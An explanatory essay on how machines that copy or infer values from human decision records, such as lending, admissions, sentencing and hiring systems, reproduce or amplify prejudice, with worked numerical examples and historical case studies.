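# Learning values from biased and self-interested human decisions

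## What a machine can learn from a record of human decisions

Value learning is the attempt to build machines that infer what people value from evidence such as their behaviour, and then act on those values. AI safety researchers took it up because human values seem too complex to write into a program by hand, as *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) argues, whereas computers already store a great deal of information about how people behave. But people choose for mixed reasons. A choice can express a value the person would defend in public, a prejudice, a mistake, or a self-interested motive the person would rather not mention.

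For decades, lenders, employers and public bodies have built systems that learn from human decisions, mostly without thinking of them as small experiments in learning values. *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (Golibersuch, 1995) describes an automated adviser on mortgage insurance that GE Mortgage Insurance Corporation had by then used across the United States for two years. Its builders combined expert knowledge entered by hand with machine learning from examples. Such systems are the closest thing we have to a field trial of learning from consequential human choices.

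### Three things to learn from one file

The machine learns from a decision record, which is a dataset of past cases and what a person decided in each. US mortgage lending data is a large public example. The FFIEC (2026), a council of US bank regulators, published the 2025 lending data of 4,782 institutions. The fields include the action taken on each application and the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. Below, x stands for everything the file contains about a case, d for the decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) and y for what happened afterwards (for example, 1 if the borrower repaid). Every row has an x and a d, but only some have a y.

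The simplest use of such a file is to predict d. A copying model estimates

P(d = 1 | x),

the probability that the person who made the earlier decisions would say yes to a case like this one. Engineers also call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning. Faced with a new applicant, the model approves if that person probably would have approved. A British medical school built such a program in the 1980s from its old admission files, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, recounts, and the recruiting model that Amazon developed and then dropped is a later case. What the model copies is the decision and not the thinking that led to it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of software that imitates teachers' essay grades. It can match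 the grades fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, since better essays tend to contain more of it, without any test of whether the essay makes sense.

An outcome model ignores the decision-maker's opinion and predicts the result:

P(y = 1 | x, d = 1).

For a new applicant, this yields a forecast, such as an 85% chance of repayment. To turn the forecast into a decision, somebody has to set a decision threshold, the probability of a good result above which the answer is yes. Somebody also has to choose what y measures, which looks easy for loans but not for jobs. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether a good employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. If poorer staff live further from work and get stuck in traffic, the second definition counts against them however well they sell. The formula includes the condition d = 1 because lenders see repayment only from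 people to whom they lent. Statisticians call this gap in the data selective labels.

The remaining option is to ask what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function r, a numerical statement of goals, that would make the observed decisions the sensible ones:

find r such that, in each case, d maximises E[ r(d, y) | x ].

E stands for the average over what might happen next, as the decision-maker sees it. Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and the abstract of their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Nobody behaves optimally all the time, so later versions assume only that people choose better options more often. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the expected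 reward from that action, including its later consequences, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. As σ approaches zero, the person becomes certain to choose an action with the highest Q. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two fields, shows that economists studying how people choose over time arrived at the same formula independently.

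The main attraction of inferring a reward function is that a machine can use it to work out which action scores best in a new case, even under conditions that the record never contained. Ng and Russell had this in mind when they called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Rawat and Rust give an economic example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had varied so little that economists could not tell directly from past data what a lower one would do. They instead estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and computed how people with those wants would respond. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. The largest published application of inverse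 reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

This technique is one form of value learning. A machine might also ask people what they prefer, or learn while working with them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive rewards according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start.

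In practice, it is easy to confuse predicting behaviour with inferring what lies behind it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for crisps, which he used to manage by buying small bags. The pantry detects that the crisps always run out and orders large bags. It predicts his eating extremely well, but he ends up eating many more crisps than he wants to, and has mixed feelings about a machine that is otherwise very useful. More data would only improve the prediction. To infer what he wants from what he eats, the designers need some account of how wants turn into behaviour, much as a submarine's crew needs the physics of sound in water to interpret a sonar echo.

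### A loan officer with two thresholds

A small invented case makes the comparison concrete. A lender gains 0.25 on every loan of 1 that a borrower repays, and loses the whole 1 when a borrower defaults. If q is the probability of repayment, the expected profit on a loan is

0.25q − (1 − q),

which is zero at q = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80 and positive above it. The formula is a standard simplification. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses it with a general interest rate z, which puts the break-even point at 1/(1 + z). Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ran one of their simulations on American credit scores with a default costing four times what a repaid loan earns, the same ratio as here. In their model a lender interested only in profit applies one threshold to everybody, provided that the score captures all there is to know about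 a person's chance of repaying.

The loan officer in this example approves applicants from group A if q is at least 0.80, but requires at least 0.90 from group B. If one applicant from each group has q = 0.85, the officer approves the applicant from group A and rejects the one from group B. The rejection costs the lender an expected 0.0625.

Suppose the record holds several thousand of these decisions, with enough detail in each file to estimate q well. A model trained to copy them will learn both thresholds, so when q is 0.85 it will approve an A and refuse a B. Deleting the column for group membership may not help if another feature, such as postcode, can serve as a proxy. If the designers grade the model by how often it agrees with the officer, it will score highly.

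An outcome model is more likely to treat the two visitors alike. Whether people repay does not depend on how strict the officer was about lending to them, so if A and B applicants with similar files repay at similar rates, the model should put both visitors at about 0.85, above the 0.80 threshold for a loan. But the officer never lent to anyone in group B below 0.90. The record therefore contains no repayment data for the people whose treatment is in question, and the model has to predict their repayment from A's borrowers or B's strongest ones.

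For group A, the officer's decisions maximise the lender's profit, so inverse reinforcement learning can explain them with profit as the reward function. For group B, it needs a reward function under which refusing profitable loans makes sense. At q = 0.90, the officer's threshold for group B, the expected profit is 0.225 − 0.10 = 0.125. One candidate is therefore profit minus a fixed charge of 0.125 on any loan to a group B borrower. Another omits the charge but counts a default by a group B borrower as a loss of 2.25 instead of 1. Both reproduce the officer's thresholds exactly.

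They come apart when conditions change. Let the gain on a repaid loan rise to 0.50. The copying model, which has only ever seen decisions made under the old terms, carries on with 0.80 and 0.90. A machine with an inferred reward function recalculates, and its threshold for A drops to 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which is what a profit-seeking lender would want. For B it drops to 0.75 under the first candidate and to about 0.82 under the second. So the extra hurdle survives into circumstances the officer never met, and its height depends on which reward function the designers' method happened to pick. (That behaviour alone cannot settle such questions is a matter of proof, and not only of small samples.)

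### Why the officer might do it

Nothing so far explains the 0.90. At least four kinds of reason would produce it.

The officer may dislike people from group B and want to be compensated for dealing with them. This is preference-based bias, which economists also call taste-based bias. It means treating a group worse or better because one dislikes or likes its members. The fixed charge of 0.125 represents this bias reasonably well.

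Or the officer may have nothing against group B but believe that its members repay less often than their files suggest, so that an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.90 seems to have a chance of 0.80. This is belief-based bias, which means treating a group differently because of beliefs about its members, whether those beliefs are true or false. Liu and colleagues treat one false belief, a bank's underestimate of a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, as a form of measurement error. Rawat and Rust model the decision-maker's rewards separately from the decision-maker's expectations about what will happen, and the analyst has to infer both. The two are much harder to separate in the data than in the mathematics. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) simulates a person who takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle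 shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. The person may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The same route would also make sense if the person wanted the café all along and took the long way to avoid a doughnut shop.

A decision may also reflect private interest, meaning a benefit to the decision-maker that is not part of the decision's purpose. For example, a manager might blame a loan officer more for bad loans to group B than for bad loans to group A. An officer who wants to avoid blame would then set a higher standard for B, even with no dislike of the group and accurate beliefs about it.

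The reason might be respectable, at least from the lender's side. If loans to group B really did cost the lender 0.125 more to administer, the 0.90 would simply account for that cost. A legitimate value here is an aim that someone in the decision-maker's role, or the people affected, could properly endorse as a reason for the decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues for holding decision-makers to something like this standard. A coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes may do so consistently, but the choice is still arbitrary because shoe colour doesn't help win races. Where the stakes are high, the chapter argues, decision-makers owe the people affected a justification. It adds that serving the decision-maker's aim well is not enough if the aim itself is objectionable. An aim can also meet only one part of the definition. Applicants from group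 B might reasonably refuse to accept administrative cost as a reason to treat them differently, even if every shareholder would accept it.

### From lending software to human values

People who hope that AI will learn human values from behaviour have a practical reason to study software for hiring and lending. Much of the research on inferring goals from choices uses small simulated worlds, such as Evans and colleagues' grid with a handful of restaurants. Loan officers and recruiters make real choices that affect people's homes and jobs, and engineers have already built systems on the results. Lending also has a numerical standard, which few other human values offer. Because repayment has a monetary value, one can identify 0.80 as the break-even point and measure how far the officer strays from it.

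The comparison is limited because most of these systems predict decisions or outcomes without trying to infer anyone's goals, an omission that Kleinberg and colleagues criticize. The systems are good evidence of what gets into the data and of what happens when a designer takes the data at face value. They are only indirect evidence of whether a more sophisticated method could separate the officer's aims from the officer's failings.

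In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two kinds of value learning. In the narrow kind, the machine learns the goals a person is pursuing at the moment, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without putting anyone out. In the ambitious kind, it learns what she wants in the very long run, well enough to carry on without her or even, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Christiano thinks it unclear how anyone would achieve ambitious learning even with unlimited computing power, since people give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. The worry about stopping at narrow learning is that capable machines will eventually make plans no human would have thought of, and somebody will need a standard for judging them.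 Christiano replies that narrow learning may achieve more than it seems to. Wanting to stay in effective control of one's machines is a fairly clear goal that a machine could learn, and help with short-term aims could include help in thinking through long-term ones.

*What is narrow value learning?*, an essay from a series on the subject, classifies nearly all work on learning preferences as narrow, including most inverse reinforcement learning. It defines narrow value learning as getting the behaviour one wants within a limited domain, so plain imitation counts as the simplest form. Christiano's definition, which is based on the goals learned, seems to exclude imitation. Under the essay's broader definition, a copy of the loan officer is already a value learner, though it can perform no better than the officer.

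The 0.90 is a problem even for the modest ambition, though. Christiano's narrow learner may correct errors that the person it serves would recognise as errors. An officer with a false belief about group B might well recognise the error when shown the repayment figures, but an officer who dislikes group B, or who is trying to avoid a manager's temper, may see nothing to correct. Lending also differs from the appointment example, where the machine observes and helps the same person. In lending, the machine observes the officer, works for the lender, and decides about the applicants.

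## How a copy of past selections reproduces prejudice

St George's Hospital Medical School in London once used a computer program that applied a double standard like the loan officer's. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, set out to automate the first screening of application forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, this stage eliminated about three-quarters of applicants, and about 70% of those who reached an interview received an offer. Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped that a program would end inconsistencies between assessors by applying the same rules to everyone.

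### A program that agreed with the panel

Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to match, and kept adjusting them. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum gives the figure as agreement in 90–95% of cases, which is a different statistic. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. Franglen fitted the rules himself, without a learning algorithm, although Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the old admission files as the program's training data. The program was still a copying model, because it was judged by whether it gave the same answer as the panel.

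The panel's answer depended partly on names. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Lower scores were better. IEEE Spectrum reports that the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, found that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score and that being a woman added three on average. Joe Collier, one of the two senior lecturers who alerted the Commission, had seen the effect on a single file. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls asking an administrator who was processing forms to enter the same applicant first as a white man, which gave a score of 19, and then as a non-white woman, which gave 37. The man would have had an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the Commission's two figures.

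According to the editorial, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. This serious wrong barely shows in a measure of overall agreement with the panel. If Franglen had removed the deductions, at most 60 rejected applicants would have gained an interview and, with the number of interviews fixed, the same number would have lost one, so the outcome would have changed for at most 6% of applicants. The program would still have matched the panel most of the time, but slightly less often than it did with the prejudice, so anyone choosing between the two versions by their agreement with the panel would have picked the prejudiced one.

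For the same reason, the agreement figure only weakly supports the editorial's best-known conclusion, that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". A panel somewhat more or less prejudiced than the program could have produced the same 90–95%. Franglen's own statements support the conclusion better. He told a school committee that he had derived the rules from data on earlier admissions, and when Collier confronted him in the office, he answered that it used to be worse.

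The assessors' objections to these applicants are less clear. *A Blot on the Profession* considers two possible reasons: that women might want time off for their families, and that some overseas doctors speak poor English. It accepts that both are real concerns but not that they justify turning people away. The concern about English did not apply here anyway, since everyone who applied on this form would have had a good command of the language. The program contained none of these reasons. Its deductions for weak grades and for foreign surnames were both just numbers that improved its match with the panel.

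The copy did make the prejudice easier to prove. Collier could enter the same applicant into the program twice, once as a man and once as a woman, in about a minute. A human panel would have remembered the first application. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that investigators caught St George's only because it had put its bias into a program. The school had a better record than most. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, which had no program to inspect. But being able to inspect a program helps little if people choose not to look. A senior committee reviewed this one before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong. The administrator raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential.

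### Why deleting the group label fails

The natural remedy is to remove sex and race from the data. An example with round numbers shows how little this can achieve.

Take 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, equally qualified. In the past, selectors said yes to 60% of A and 30% of B. The designers of a copying model delete the group column but leave in one other feature, perhaps a postcode or a type of school, which is present in 90% of B and 10% of A. Within each group, this feature made no difference to the selectors. The model now has only the proxy to go on, and the record looks like this:

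| | From A | From B | Selected in the past | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the proxy | 100 | 900 | 60 + 270 = 330 | 0.33 |
| Lacks the proxy | 900 | 100 | 540 + 30 = 570 | 0.57 |

The average score in each group follows from how many of its members have the proxy:

A: 0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.57 = 0.546

B: 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.57 = 0.354

The gap was 30 points and is now 19. Deletion has also moved some of the harm around. The 100 members of A who happen to have the proxy used to have a 60% chance and now score 0.33, while the 100 members of B who lack it have gained. (These are average scores. If the designers turn them into a yes or no with a cut-off, the gap can become wider than it was in the first place.)

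In this example, the share of the gap that survives is the square of the correlation between the proxy and the group. The correlation is 0.8, so 0.64 of the gap survives, or 19 points out of 30. A weaker proxy, present in 70% of B and 30% of A, has a correlation of 0.4 and preserves only 0.16 of the gap, or about 5 points. But real files contain many weak proxies, and a model can combine them. Three proxies of that strength, if they are unrelated to one another within each group, preserve 11 points.

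Testing the model against the record will not reveal the problem. Suppose the designers take the model's likelier answer in each case and count how often it matches what the selectors did. With the group label, the model matches 65% of the selectors' decisions. With only the proxy, it matches 62%. With neither, it gives everyone the same score of 0.45, so it predicts a no for everybody and matches 55%. But the groups are equally qualified, so this last model is the only one of the three that treats them correctly, even though it has the lowest accuracy on the test.

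### Sentencing without the race column

The courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, have used a sentencing tool that had its race column removed. The tool recommends a sentence and the court decides. The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems, and a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu first used it in February 2020, for two defendants who had pleaded guilty (SoyaCincau, 2020). The aim was consistent sentencing, which was also Franglen's second aim. Disruptive Tech Asia quoted the region's chief judge at a demonstration as hoping for "not one magistrate giving a fine and another giving two years' imprisonment". The pilot covered drug possession and rape and drew on cases from 2014 to 2019, with inputs such as the age of the accused and the type and weight of the drugs.

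The company said it had removed the race variable to address concerns about bias (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2022). The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, called such measures valuable but said they did not make the system perfect. It also considered five years of cases a rather small base. The remaining inputs could still be proxies for ethnicity, depending on who gets charged with what in Sabah and Sarawak. For instance, if the police arrest one community mostly for one kind of drug, the type of drug is a proxy. The designers would have to keep the race data, at least for testing, to check for such proxies.

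A single sentencing tool can make magistrates' sentences more alike only if they follow it. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* reported that the man in the first case was jailed for nine months, as the tool had recommended. The other defendant was accused of possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, and counsel objected that the recommendation might affect the court's thinking, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Khazanah later analysed cases in the two states and found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them (MalaysiaNow, 2022). That is a low figure for a tool built from the courts' own past sentences. The tool may have copied those sentences poorly, or judges may have known things about the cases that the inputs left out.

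### What a zero weight means

Researchers in the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin deleted the labels, then put them back as a test, and their admissions model did not use them. The system, GRADE, scored applicants to the PhD programme from 2013 to 2019. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a clear example of a model that copies past decisions. The researchers trained it on 1,467 applications from the previous four years, each paired with the committee's decision to admit or reject. The department converted the model's estimated probability of admission into a score from 0 to 5.

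In 2013 the scores sorted 588 new applicants into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Only the middle group needed a full review. For the others, a reviewer could check the model's score, which took about a fifth of the time, and the department estimated that this saved 74% of its reviewing hours. GRADE predicted the final decision correctly for 87.1% of applicants, but Waters and Miikkulainen point out that rejecting everybody would have been right 84.4% of the time. The model was much better at identifying applicants the committee was sure to reject, and could find about half of them with almost no mistakes. Even these figures may overstate its accuracy, because the committee could see GRADE's scores when it made the decisions that the researchers used to evaluate the model.

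The applicant's last university was among the features with the most weight. GRADE represented each university by its past success with the committee. If n⁺ applicants from a university had got in and n⁻ had not, the estimated chance of admission was

(α + n⁺) / (α + n⁺ + β + n⁻),

which the system then expressed as log odds. The constants α and β keep the estimate near a typical value for universities with few past applicants. With α = 1 and β = 9, for example, a university that had sent 20 applicants and seen six of them admitted would get 7/30, or 23%. A university that had sent 20 and seen none admitted would get 1/30, or 3%. If the committee had underrated the second university, its next applicant would start from that low figure however good she was. The researchers also surveyed faculty members to sort universities into "elite", "good" and "other", so the professors' opinions of universities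 entered the model twice.

When Waters and Miikkulainen added gender, ethnicity and national origin as features, all three received a weight of zero. They took this to indicate that the department admitted people on academic merit. Miikkulainen repeated the argument seven years later in The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), saying that reviewers had not used these features. Inside Higher Ed reported critics' reply that attendance at a women's college or historically Black university, or the wording of a recommendation letter, can convey the same information.

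The critics are right that the zeros prove less than the researchers thought, and the method explains why. GRADE chose its weights to minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights).

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so a feature's weight stays at exactly zero unless the feature improves the predictions by more than the penalty, given everything else in the model. Of 427 features, 369 ended up with zero weight. One was the applicant's average grade in graduate school, and few people would conclude from this that the professors never looked at it. At the 2013 admission rate, the training record would have contained only about 230 admissions, so a modest bias against a small group could easily have too little effect on the predictions to outweigh the penalty.

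The zero weights are evidence against a large, direct penalty for being a woman or belonging to a minority. In the example of the two groups, a model with access to both the proxy and the group label would put its weight on the label, because the selectors used the label. If the Texas committee had applied a deduction as crude as the one at St George's, it would probably have shown up in the weights. But the zeros are almost no evidence about whether the committee underrated certain universities, or whether professors elsewhere wrote less enthusiastic letters for women. A direct test would have compared scores across groups. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed that he was surprised to find no sign of such an audit.

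The university always stressed that at least one person looked at every application. Steve Rolston, a physicist at the University of Maryland who heard the researchers present GRADE in 2020, doubted that this was much protection, since a low score would influence how the reader saw the file. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the same tendency, known as automation bias, and adds that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. On the day of the talk, the department announced on Twitter that it had dropped GRADE, and mentioned that the software could encode bias. The university later told Texas Standard that the software had become too difficult to maintain.

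### Amazon's missing label

Amazon's engineers tried to remove bias from a recruiting tool by deleting individual words. Most of what the public knows about the project comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the work. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés went back ten years, and most came from men.

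By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not neutral in rating candidates for software jobs and other technical posts. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and it downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

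The engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms they had found. According to Dastin's sources, the models could still have discriminated in other ways. With 50,000 terms available, they probably would have. "Executed" is a very weak proxy for being a man, but the models could use hundreds of similar terms, and the vocabulary was too large to check by hand.

Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations when searching for new hires but had never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

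Amazon never disclosed what the models in its recruiting tool had to predict, so the public record does not establish the common claim that the tool learned sexism from recruiters, though it may have. Dastin says only that the models learned from patterns in résumés submitted to the company. The label could have been who received an offer, who got an interview, or who already worked there, and the penalty on the word "women's" would mean something different in each case.

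Suppose that recruiters were fair and hired one in ten of the men and one in ten of the women who applied, but that nine applicants in ten were men. A model trained to predict which applicants were hired would not penalize the word "women's". Now suppose that the engineers trained the model to distinguish Amazon's staff from people in general, half of whom are women. If the word appears on a fifth of women's résumés and on no men's, it appears on 2% of the staff's résumés and 10% of everyone's. The model would treat the word as a strong sign that a person does not belong at Amazon, even though no recruiter had rejected anyone because of it. So the penalty could reflect prejudiced decisions or only a shortage of women among the applicants. Amazon never published the size of the penalties or said whether they had kept anyone from getting a job.

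### A lender's earlier discretion

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. In its press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "training its models based on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The allegation seems to cover several models trained to copy human decisions.

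The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* is narrower and distinguishes between two of Earnest's products. For refinancing student loans, Earnest used a scorecard. Its staff chose variables and weights that they thought would predict default, and the attorney general alleges that they chose arbitrarily. That is a questionable way to forecast repayment, but it does not copy anyone's decisions on applications. The attorney general alleges copying only in the model for new student loans, a product launched in 2019, saying that Earnest designed the model "in part or in whole" to replicate decisions on refinancing applicants. Earnest denied all the allegations, and the settlement includes no admission.

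If the allegation is true, the model learned from flawed human decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice overrule the refinancing scorecard on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no rule for weighing them. Someone with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that the score did not justify, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results. Employees discussed the biases of individual underwriters in internal messages. The document gives no figures for how different racial groups fared under this discretion, so it does not show how much prejudice the model could have copied.

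Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing scorecard included a proxy, the cohort default rate, which is the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant could lose points because other people who had attended the same college had defaulted. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. Removing the variable from the scorecard would not have changed past decisions. If the later model learned from decisions made in that period, it could have picked up the effect of the default rate from any feature related to it. As part of the settlement, Earnest agreed not to use the default rate or a college's rank in any future model.

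### Models trained on the people already employed

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of hiring software so far, covers about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by a company called pymetrics, which measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role, chosen by the employer, from random profiles in the pymetrics database. The models therefore did not learn from accept-or-reject decisions. They recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, which meant that they resembled the staff more than the random profiles.

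Past hiring decisions affect such a model only indirectly, through who is on the staff and whom the employer picks as examples. The set-up is the same as in the second version of the Amazon example, where a model can mark down a group that recruiters never treated unfairly. The audit is therefore poor evidence about how faithfully models copy prejudiced decisions, but it is good evidence about proxies, because the models had no names, photographs or résumés and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model.

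Gaps between groups appeared anyway. US regulators look for adverse impact, where a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the test is meant for one job at a time. When they applied it that way, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. Most applicants did not state their race, so the researchers expect the true totals to be higher. They did not test whether the games predict performance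 at work, so it is unclear how much of the gap an employer could defend.

St George's could turn applicants away only from its own school, but when many employers buy their models from one company, an applicant who does badly on one model is likely to do badly on others, especially because pymetrics reuses the results of the games for 330 days. The audit found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation from any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and there the rejections looked independent. No one seems to be rejected by every model. When Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants on 495 models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. But people applying to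 the kinds of job they might realistically want would need to send 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, whereas ten would be enough if the decisions were independent.

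## Why a copy can be steadier or more extreme than the people it copies

A model that copies human decisions learns prejudice from them, but not necessarily to the same degree. It can be less erratic than the people it copies, which spares some applicants an unusually hostile assessor, and still turn a modest gap between two groups into a very large one.

### What averaging removes

Suppose several selectors mark application forms out of 100. The mark that one selector gives to one applicant is

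mark = merit + shared bias + personal bias + noise.

Merit is what the form deserves. Shared bias is what the selectors, on average, add or take away because of the applicant's group. Personal bias is how far this selector departs from that average. Noise is whatever would change if the same selector read the same form on another day, for example because they were tired or had just read a brilliant form.

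Suppose three selectors mark equal numbers of forms. One deducts 10 points from applicants in group B, one deducts 5 and one deducts nothing. Their shared bias is the average deduction of 5 points, and their personal biases are 5 points harsher than that, zero and 5 points kinder. Noise that typically moves a single mark by 10 points moves the average of 100 marks by about 1 point and the average of 10,000 marks by about 0.1. A model that learns from all the marks together will therefore deduct almost exactly 5 points from everyone in group B.

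On average, group B is no better off. An applicant from B used to lose 0, 5 or 10 points depending on which selector assessed the form, and now loses 5 every time. This helps applicants who would have had the harshest selector at the expense of those who would have had the fair one. Franglen could get the consistency he wanted at St George's and still keep the deduction for a foreign name, because consistency removes only the differences between assessors.

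Personal biases cancel only if they are opposed and carry similar weight in the record. If the harshest selector handled 80% of the forms and the other two 10% each, the copy would deduct 8.5 points. A model of one selector removes that person's noise but not their bias.

### Models that beat their experts

Removing noise can make a copy more accurate than the person it copies. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Each psychologist saw 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic each patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg then found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted the ratings. He built these models without using the patients' actual diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 predicted the diagnoses better than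 the psychologists they imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Even when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they predicted better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

His mathematics shows where the improvement comes from. Apart from a small term for patterns that a weighted sum cannot express,

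accuracy of the psychologist = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ.

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis. G measures how closely the psychologist's weighted sum agrees with that best one. Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's own ratings, and it falls below 1 when the psychologist is inconsistent. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, and their product is the model's 0.31. Multiplying by Rₛ, which was 0.77, lowers the psychologist's own figure to 0.24, and the omitted term raises it to about 0.28.

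Pooling worked better than modelling. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses. We would expect this from the equation for the marks, since pooling cancels personal quirks as well as noise. A model of the pooled ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the model could remove little more, and it also lost some useful patterns.

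Psychologists call this method bootstrapping. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that it succeeded in study after study and knew of only one published exception. In that study, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the firms on average, and models of them were right about 72%. Goldberg later rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and found that most of the models then beat their loan officers. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, by itself, was right about 80% of the firms.)

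Dawes and a colleague tested whether models of experts do well because they capture the experts' wisdom without their failings. They gave the models random weights, fixing only whether each feature should count for or against. Across five data sets, these random models did about as well on average as the models of experts, and models that weighted every feature equally did better still in all five. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding up sensible features consistently, and the experts' particular weights contributed little.

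None of these studies measured prejudice, which would barely have affected the measure of success they used. Suppose a selector deducts 5 points from applicants in group B, who make up half of the total. Merit and the noise in the selector's marks each typically vary by 10 points. The selector's marks then have a correlation of 0.70 with merit. Removing the prejudice but not the noise raises this to 0.71. A copy that removes the noise but keeps the whole deduction reaches 0.97, provided that the form shows merit clearly. An employer who compared the copy with the selector would see a large improvement and might reasonably assume that the prejudice had gone too.

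Goldberg quotes a 1965 textbook in which Cronbach and Gleser praise this kind of model for its consistency but warn that it will reproduce any misconception the judges share.

### How a cut-off widens a gap

The steadier copy can also reject more of group B than the selector did. Suppose the top half of applicants get an interview. The noisy selector picks 57% of A and 43% of B, while the noiseless copy picks 60% of A and 40% of B. Both apply the same 5-point deduction, but the deduction decides more cases in the copy because there is no noise to push some B applicants over the line and some A applicants under it.

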